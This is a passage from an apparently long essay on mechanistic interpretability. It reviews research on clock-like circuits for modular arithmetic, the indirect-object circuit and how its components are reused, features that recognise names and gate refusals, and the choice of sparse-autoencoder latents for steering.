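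In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same architecture with the same settings to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 2 and 4, and look up the sixth power, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by rotation if it arranged the numbers around the circle by exponent.

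The trained network did this. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their exponents, four key frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons each responded almost entirely to a single frequency. In the ordinary order, there were no key frequencies and no neuron responded this selectively. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks in the ordinary order and concluded that multiplication used every frequency, because they could not see the features without the right guess about the method. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations rather than from ablations, but the patterns are very clear and appeared in about 80% of training runs from different random starting points.

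In modular addition, the method largely determines the features and is little more than a set of operations on them. It consists of placing two numbers on a circle, rotating, and seeing where the result lands, so it can't be described without the circles.

Data structures and procedures in programming are related in the same way. A printed phone book lists names alphabetically, so a reader can find one quickly by opening the book in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. The order and the search can be described separately, but the search fails on an unordered list, and the order is no help without some way of searching. Programmers don't divide software into data-structure programs and procedure programs just because the two can be described separately. Marr had a similar reason for keeping representation and algorithm on one level.

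Training also doesn't seem to have produced the features before the method. Nanda and colleagues tracked how concentrated the network's weights were on a few frequencies. The concentration rose sharply between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, both in the matrix that encodes the input numbers and in the one that produces the logits. By then the network could already compute answers by rotation, although leftover memorisation still interfered on new pairs.

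### One representation, several procedures

Alphabetical order in the phone book is useful for more than one procedure, such as merging two lists or finding everyone called Murphy. If the same circles can also serve different procedures, then describing them does not settle which algorithm the network uses. This is the best argument for distinguishing the representation from the algorithm.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that this happens in modular addition. They studied a simplified transformer that always gives both numbers equal attention. It puts the numbers on circles too, but then averages the two points instead of rotating one of them. The average of two points on a circle lies inside it. Its direction from the centre gives half the angle of the sum (or the exact opposite direction), which the MLP then doubles. The score for each candidate becomes

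|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

where the first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the rotation method the Clock. When they restricted the simplified network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

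In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, one frequency at a time. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as expected if the points are averaged, rather than forming the circle expected if they are rotated. Hundreds of newly trained networks with the two kinds of attention were also nearly indistinguishable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes such networks as running one algorithm at a more abstract level. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza are a poor example of one representation serving two procedures. The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts when deciding whether two mechanisms are the same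 type, a difficulty that Onishi and Serpico identified.

A better example comes from language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers in a shape they call a helix, which combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks size. To test whether the models use it, they replaced a number's activation with the point for a different number on a fitted helix. For addition in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the answer for the substituted number by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the substituted number's actual activation and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial curve with as many terms.

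They repeated the test on other tasks. One task asked for *x* given that *x* minus some number is zero, so the model only had to return the number. The helix raised the correct answer's logit by 4.56, the polynomial by 2.98 and the full activation by 6.70. Returning a number is a different procedure from adding to it, but it seems to use some of the same circles. But for division by 5 with the remainder dropped, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix, so the circles may not matter for that task.

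Knowing the features can also leave the procedure open in a single network. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the MLP and what came out, and had checked on every input that the result fitted the multiplications in the identities. They did not know how the neurons multiplied. One later guess was that they approximated squares, since *xy* is the difference between (*x*+*y*)²/4 and (*x*−*y*)²/4. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different answer in networks of the Pizza type. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. That area is an integral, which comes to

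∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

over a full turn of φ. ReLU is the neuron's nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and φ is an offset that differs from neuron to neuron. The approximation works because the offsets are spread fairly evenly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar effect in two-layer networks as a majority vote, in which each neuron's answer is biased but the biases cancel.

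Yip and colleagues' discovery changed the account of the procedure but not of its input and output features. This is good evidence that describing the features is distinct from describing the procedure. But the distinction is between two parts of one circuit, the states the network passes through and the weights that take it from one state to the next, and every circuit has both.

### Circles that nothing uses

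A border would also be easier to defend if features could exist without a procedure that used them. Nanda and colleagues' network encoded the input numbers partly with a sixth frequency that later parts of the network barely used. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in their simplified network. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, compared with only 16.7% for the extra ones. They conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to cover the pairs that the main circles handled badly, and that the network later stopped relying on them.

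Periodic patterns can arise even when a system has no arithmetic to do. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number encodings of every system they examined, including older word embeddings (a fixed list of numbers for each word, learned from which words occur together). The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

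A periodic pattern in a network's encodings of numbers need not be usable. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear classifier using its encodings predicted a number's final digit no better than chance. The classifier did well on the transformer's encodings. In the LSTM, the average encodings for the ten final digits differed, but the encodings of numbers with the same final digit varied so much that the groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues conclude that inferring modular structure from periodic patterns alone is unreliable, and cite Nanda and colleagues as an example of this inference. The criticism is fair as far as the patterns go, but Nanda and colleagues also had evidence from ablations.

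Sometimes a classifier can decode information that the network no longer uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count shapes in an image. In the final layers, a classifier could decode the total count from the activation at a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement could change the answer, even though the count was much harder to decode there.

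Whether the unused circles are features without an algorithm depends on the definition of "feature". If anything decodable counts, they are, but then many features are not part of any circuit, and for those there is no feature circuit to classify. On Williams and colleagues' definition of representation, the unused circles represent nothing, so they would not count as features.

### Whether features are the primitives of computation

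Some researchers define features as the primitives of a network's computation, meaning the variables that would appear in a compact program equivalent to the network. The circles in modular addition are among the few features that clearly fit this definition. Critics within the field doubt that the idea extends to whole language models, and especially that a complete list of a model's features would fully explain it.

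A program's variables need not stand for anything outside the program. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is not a property of the program's input or output. Researchers usually interpret a sparse autoencoder's latent by looking at the texts that activate it, so they could easily miss a network's equivalent of a counter.

A deeper objection is that naming a feature can postpone the explanation. If a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to know how it computes that feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related argument about minds. A chess player may have an inner picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to choose a move, and we can't keep explaining that choice with further pictures. At some point the player's knowledge must be tacit, present in what the system does without any part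 that represents it. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may prefer one move to another without holding any state that represents its reason.

Modular addition fits this argument surprisingly well. The network has directions for the positions of *a*, *b* and their sum, but no direction for the rule that connects them. The angle-addition identities describe what the weights do, so a list of all the network's features would leave out the addition.

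Features can still be useful units of explanation. They can identify cases to test, as with the eggs and cubes, and a list may be the most compact description of what a language model knows about celebrities' birthdays.

### Counting the characters in a line

In larger models, researchers can sometimes describe the same computation both as interacting features and as geometry. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

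The researchers began with a dictionary of features learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They found ten features for the character count, each active over a range of values, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. In this description, count features and line-width features together activate features for being near the end of the line. These features and a feature for the planned word together activate a feature that predicts a line break.

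They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Each of the ten features corresponds to a place on this curve. Two or three are active at a time, and their strengths give a position between those places. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

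The geometry made the comparison step much easier to understand. Line width has its own curve, and one attention head's query-key matrix rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Described in terms of features, the same step consists of many separate interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" and say that the geometric description can reduce it.

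They treat neither description as the correct one. They found the features first and used them to find the curves, and the geometric method is hard to apply unless researchers already know which quantity to look for. But a feature such as "35 to 55 characters" is a poor candidate for a primitive of this computation, because the head acts on the curve as a whole.

As in modular addition, the shape suits the method. If the model stored the count and the width along straight lines, multiplying them would give a number that kept growing, with no peak near the end of the line of text. A rotation can produce that peak if the values lie on suitable curves. The curve's finer ripples have another explanation. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest, and similar ripples appeared whenever they packed many points into a few dimensions. Other researchers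 have found comparable curves in representations of colours and years. Some of the shape therefore seems to come from the need to keep many values distinct in a small space, regardless of how the model uses them.

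## The indirect-object circuit, a behaviour built from shared parts

The best-known behavioural circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the finished sentence, John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification* (IOI).

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. A head belongs to the circuit only if it affects this one choice, but the researchers named the circuit's parts after procedures.

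### How the model picks the other name

Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56. To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen routes only, with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell, the head mattered on that route. They started with the heads that act directly on the prediction and worked backwards.

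Researchers identified 26 attention heads in the circuit and grouped them into seven classes. Together, the heads roughly follow this procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
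| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the marked word and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if researchers remove the name movers |

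The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject. These heads pass on two kinds of information, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by giving the model the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that the effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal *t* works the same way, but is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

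Induction heads follow a well-understood procedure, but they evidently play an unexpected role in this circuit. They normally promote whatever followed the earlier copy of a word, which would be "went" in this sentence. Here, their output matters because it indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this.

None of the classes deals with indirect objects as such. In this account, the model avoids a repeated name without using grammar, which suggests that it could fail if both names were repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. One could predict this weakness from the description of the procedure but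 not from the name of the behaviour.

The procedure is only an approximation. If both names occur twice, discarding repeated names leaves no name to output, yet the model preferred the right name about 77% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends the test to prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice, where suppressing the most repeated name should produce "John".

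### Where the circuit ends

Choosing the IOI task determines much of what belongs to the circuit, as Craver's argument would suggest, but several other decisions also affected the list of 26 attention heads.

Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer out of the circuit. The model could usually do the task with any one of these layers removed, except the first, but it failed when the researchers removed all the later layers together. They included backup heads because removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as other heads took over. They kept the eight heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

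Which parts count as the circuit also depends on the comparison sentences. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences about three different people. Those sentences also call for a name at the end, so the averages preserve the information that a name comes next. Parts that supply only this information fall outside the circuit, although the model could hardly do the task without them.

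The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference in this test. A smaller circuit, with half as many heads and no backup or negative ones, did about as well, so the score could not establish which heads belonged in the circuit. The larger circuit better predicted the effect of removing further heads, but the researchers still found combinations whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that such scores depend heavily on how the ablation is done. For instance, Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

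Changing the prompts can also change the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of the IOI task that varied the number of people, the syntax, or whether people were identified by names or single letters. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested it on another version. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only three of the 21 pairs. In 14 pairs only one did, and in four neither did.

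They also showed that a circuit can score well even when more than one mechanism is involved. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched for a single circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuits they had found for each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60. Only 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit belonged to both separate circuits, but researchers who mistook the mixture for one behaviour would still have found a circuit that scored well.

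*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit for one prompt at a time instead of averaging over prompts. The IOI circuits it found fall into distinct clusters, and heads receive different signals in different clusters. In GPT-2, the cluster depends heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. Across languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. An analyst might therefore find one circuit by listing only the components, but several by also recording the signals between them.

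The behaviour can also survive a large change in the circuit. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two models that developers had retrained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The retrained models still got about 90% and 88% of IOI sentences right, but the overlap between the thousand most important connections before and after retraining was only 19% in one model and 9% in the other. The researchers caution that such a list is not a complete circuit, so some of the original mechanism may survive outside it. A much smaller circuit, a single layer with two heads, can solve a simplified version of the task, according to a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

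### Heads that also choose colours

If the parts of the IOI circuit carry out general procedures, they should also contribute to other behaviours. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found much the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then tested whether its parts were reused in a second task. This task describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They chose it because it seemed to need a similar strategy, picking one item from several in the text and copying it.

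With a cut-off at the most important 2% of heads, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) belonged to both. In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly between these steps, where three *content-gatherer heads* direct the movers towards the right object. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads instead direct the movers away from the wrong name, so detecting a repetition has opposite effects in the two tasks.

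GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts.

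The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. A negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was almost certain to help. Accuracy also reached 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads, which is better evidence because those heads had too little direct effect on the output to explain the gain. Their effect on the mover heads apparently works for colours as well as names. The description of what inhibition heads do to mover heads gives a reason to expect this, which the label "indirect-object circuit" does not.

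Overlap was much lower for less similar tasks. Merullo and colleagues found 18 components that help GPT-2 Medium choose a plausible end year for an event, and only three of them were in the IOI circuit. Of the 16 components for naming a country's capital, four were in the IOI circuit, although four of the seven mover heads were the same. The 78% overlap also depends on the cut-off and the model. In GPT-2 Large, the two original tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, and in GPT-2 XL they shared none. Many of the heads in these larger models still did the same jobs on both tasks. Two behaviours may therefore share a procedure even when their most important heads differ.

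### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks may share a component because they share a procedure, or because the model needs that component for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that high overlap is compatible with either explanation. They asked whether a circuit is *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and whether it is *specific*, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

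They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the parts by a fast approximation of patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of its examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and then for individual MLP neurons, using two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

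In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. The specificity gap is how much further accuracy on a task fell, on average, when the researchers removed that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Parts | Ranking method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
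| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur reliably across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms a task nearly as much as removing its own. For most tasks, removing the component circuit still did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task far more than other tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

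They also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Except for addition, these removals harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy when they removed its exclusive components, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

The result for components is weaker evidence about heads such as name movers than it might seem. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up over 90% of the EAP-IG component circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers among its 234 components, so nearly all of them fit into the top 10%, and removing them will probably hurt performance on most tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left MLP layers out, so the two studies use "the IOI circuit" for quite different sets of components.

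The ranking method affects which components a circuit includes at least as much as the task does. Two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. If the method matters more than the behaviour, the behaviour alone cannot determine which components belong to the circuit.

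In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits built from features, the latents of sparse autoencoders, showed much the same trade-off between specificity and consistency as neuron circuits, though with about a tenth as many parts. Many researchers would expect features to do better than either neurons or components. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7%, while component circuits had practically no gap. Average consistency was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but at least 91% on every task for components. These results are preliminary and come from one small model, and some of the autoencoders rebuilt its activations rather poorly.

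IOI was an exception at the finer levels. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged, as did removing the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples. But when Li and Subramani removed each example's own most important latents, the log-probability of the right name fell sharply, by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. This would make sense if some latents stand for particular names, since a latent for "Mary" would not help in a sentence about Matthew and Robert. The examples could still share a procedure, such as avoiding the repeated name, even though it works on different features each time.

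### Sharing organs

These results make it harder to argue that behavioural circuits are a distinct kind, because listing the parts behind a behaviour hasn't given a set that is both stable and specific to it. If researchers list whole components, the set is barely specific to the behaviour. If they list neurons or features instead, the set is more specific but changes from one example to the next.

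A defender could reply that real systems often share parts. The pharynx, the passage behind the nose and mouth, carries both air and food. Anatomists count it as part of both the respiratory and digestive systems, and this doesn't make either system less real. Li and Subramani consider the possibility that training produces reusable pieces of computation because they help a model to generalise. If so, we should expect circuits to overlap.

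This is a good answer to the objection that the parts are not exclusive. Two systems may differ in how their parts are connected, but Li and Subramani removed whole components, which cuts all of a component's connections at once. Blocking the pharynx likewise stops both breathing and swallowing. Rai, Geva and Yao instead kept a circuit's own connections and disabled the rest, and found much more separation. On their scale, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Both findings could be correct if the tasks need many of the same components but route information between them differently. Researchers could check this by repeating Li and Subramani's comparison, removing connections rather than components.

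The analogy with the digestive system is less helpful on consistency. Digestion uses largely the same organs, connected in the same way, from one meal to the next, but the IOI circuit varies with the order of the names or the wording of the sentence. "The IOI circuit" may therefore refer to several overlapping systems that happen to give the same answer.

Even if the IOI circuit is a real system, "behavioural circuit" need not be a real kind. The best candidate for a real kind within the circuit is probably the link between inhibition heads and mover heads. This link has similar effects on names and colours, and researchers identify it by the procedure it carries out.

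## Recognising a name and declining to answer, where the labels separate

Induction heads, the refusal direction and the indirect-object circuit each fit more than one label. A circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to better support the view that the labels name separate things. Some of the model's features indicate whether a name is familiar, others make the model decline to answer, and researchers have traced connections between the two groups.

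Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. But when they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Guessing makes sense for a model trained to predict text, since the next word is very likely to be a sport. Later training teaches the chat assistant not to guess, and the researchers wanted to find the mechanism that stops it from guessing.

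### Tracing a single answer

The researchers first trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace Haiku's MLP neurons. An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, which features were active and how much each one raised or lowered the others and the final logits. The researchers removed the parts of the graph that had little influence on the answer, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

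The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku. On each prompt, error nodes that nobody can interpret make up the difference. The replacement also copies Haiku's attention patterns, so a graph can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or weakening the same features in Haiku itself. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are successes rather than a random sample.

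### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In the question about Batkin, sport features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly to apologise. Some of the input to the "can't answer" features comes from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model seems to decline by default. The rest comes from a group of unfamiliar-name features, which get their input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names. This suggests that the model treats any name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

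When the prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of known-name and known-answer features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball". Both the Jordan features and a general tendency to name a sport support that answer.

Changing these features in Haiku mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, perhaps because the known-name features were still inhibiting the refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, which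 Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can misfire when the model knows a name but not the answer. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, it named a famous image classification paper that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of their study, it declined. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline. For Batson, none of the known-answer features was active, and activating them made the model invent a paper.

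"Known answer" may therefore be the wrong name for these features. They may detect only that a name is familiar, which usually goes with having an answer. Or they may represent having an answer, and the model was mistaken about Karpathy. Researchers could test this by asking the model many questions it can't answer about famous people. If the features respond to familiarity, they should be active almost every time.

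### A detector that came before the behaviour

The test of separate manipulation calls for a detector that works without its usual behaviour. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something close to this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Then they recorded which sparse-autoencoder latents were active on the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown names is

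*s* = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

and the score for known names is the reverse. For each score, they chose the latent whose worst result across the four categories was the highest, which rules out latents that work only for songs, say. In the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, the known-name latent is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-name latent on the invented "20 Angry Men".

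The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their latents also affected the behaviour of the chat model built from it. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name latent made the smaller model decline to answer nearly every time. Preventing every part of the model from writing in that latent's direction greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the known-name latent reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

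Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training gave an existing mechanism a new use. If so, a model can recognise names before it learns to decline, and the two are separate at least in when they form. The steering result is less convincing, because the added vector was about twice as long as the whole activation.

Strengthening the unknown-name latent also made certain attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name, even when the model knew it. A model may therefore decline partly because it failed to retrieve any facts, and not only because an unfamiliar name triggers refusal directly. An attribution graph would not show this route because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

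Models also differ in whether they ever decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared how a panel of models responded to names of varying fame. Refusals became rarer as recognition rose, but some models never declined and always produced a confident biography. Their answers alone can't show whether those models fail to detect that a name is unfamiliar or detect it and answer anyway.

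### What activates a latent and what it promotes

One well-traced circuit can't show that detecting and acting usually belong to different parts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored thousands of latents on both. They first applied the matrix that produces the logits to each latent's direction, and listed the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. The *input score* is the share of the latent's strongest trigger tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they ran the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and amplified the latent. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

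(1 − *r*/*V*) *p*

where *r* is its rank, *p* its probability and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this quantity over a run without the amplification.

The researchers scored 100 random latents in each layer of the two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. A latent for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output, and moderate amplification led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

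The lack of overlap is partly due to how the scores work. To score well on both, a latent has to be active on a word and then promote the same word, but a language model predicts the next word, and texts seldom repeat a word immediately. One of the few latents with fairly high scores on both (0.87 and 0.22) was active on "contact" and made the model write "lenses". If it had promoted only "lenses", its input score would have been zero even though it would still have detected "contact", so a low input score doesn't show that a latent detects nothing.

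Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and Ferrando and colleagues found their best detectors of known and unknown names in those layers. Familiarity isn't tied to particular tokens, so those detectors would probably score low on both too, even though they affect whether the model declines to answer.

The scores meet the test of prediction in one respect, since a latent with a high output score is likely to be in a late layer. But this is less informative than it sounds, because the output of a late latent passes through few remaining layers, so the tokens it directly promotes are naturally a better guide to its final effect.

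Researchers who draw attribution graphs make a similar distinction. Lindsey and colleagues found that paths usually begin with features for tokens in the prompt, continue through more abstract features and end with features that promote particular words, such as "say Austin". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated labeller may use "say X" only if X consistently comes right after the words that activate the feature. This rule doesn't depend on what the feature does. Lindsey and colleagues also found late features that are active just before "Austin" but make the model *less* likely to say it, and under this rule those could be labelled "say Austin" too. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also assigns features to roles by when they are active. Its four roles include "say X" and don't correspond to the three labels either.

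### Choosing latents for steering

If a latent's triggers often differ from its effects, researchers who want to steer a model should choose latents by their effects. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Using only latents with high output scores, they got steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of the larger Gemma, about three times what the AxBench paper had reported for sparse autoencoders. But they also beat the paper's results without any selection, scoring 0.293 and 0.387, so selection itself improved the result by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also found that latents chosen by their influence on the output had larger steering effects than latents chosen by how well they tracked a concept.

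A clear trigger is still some guide to how well a latent steers. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and measured how well a language model could predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts would activate it. The rank correlation between this measure and steering performance was 0.30, which means that in a random pair of autoencoders, the one that scores higher on this measure also steers better about 65% of the time. The researchers found no such link once they had selected the latents that changed the model's predictions most. But this comparison used the improvement due to selection, not the final steering score, so it doesn't show that clear triggers stop mattering among the best latents.

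A latent's steering score also depends on other latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a latent needs less amplification to make a model refuse when its direction is close to those of many other latents, because steering also pushes the activation along their directions.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on text where an AI disclaims human qualities. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With moderate amplification, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. With twice as much amplification, the disclaimers disappeared. A similar latent in Gemma gave a cleaner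 result. When the researchers steered against it, the model switched to a collective "we". A single steering test might therefore miss many of a latent's effects.

### Coffee, coffins and pigeons

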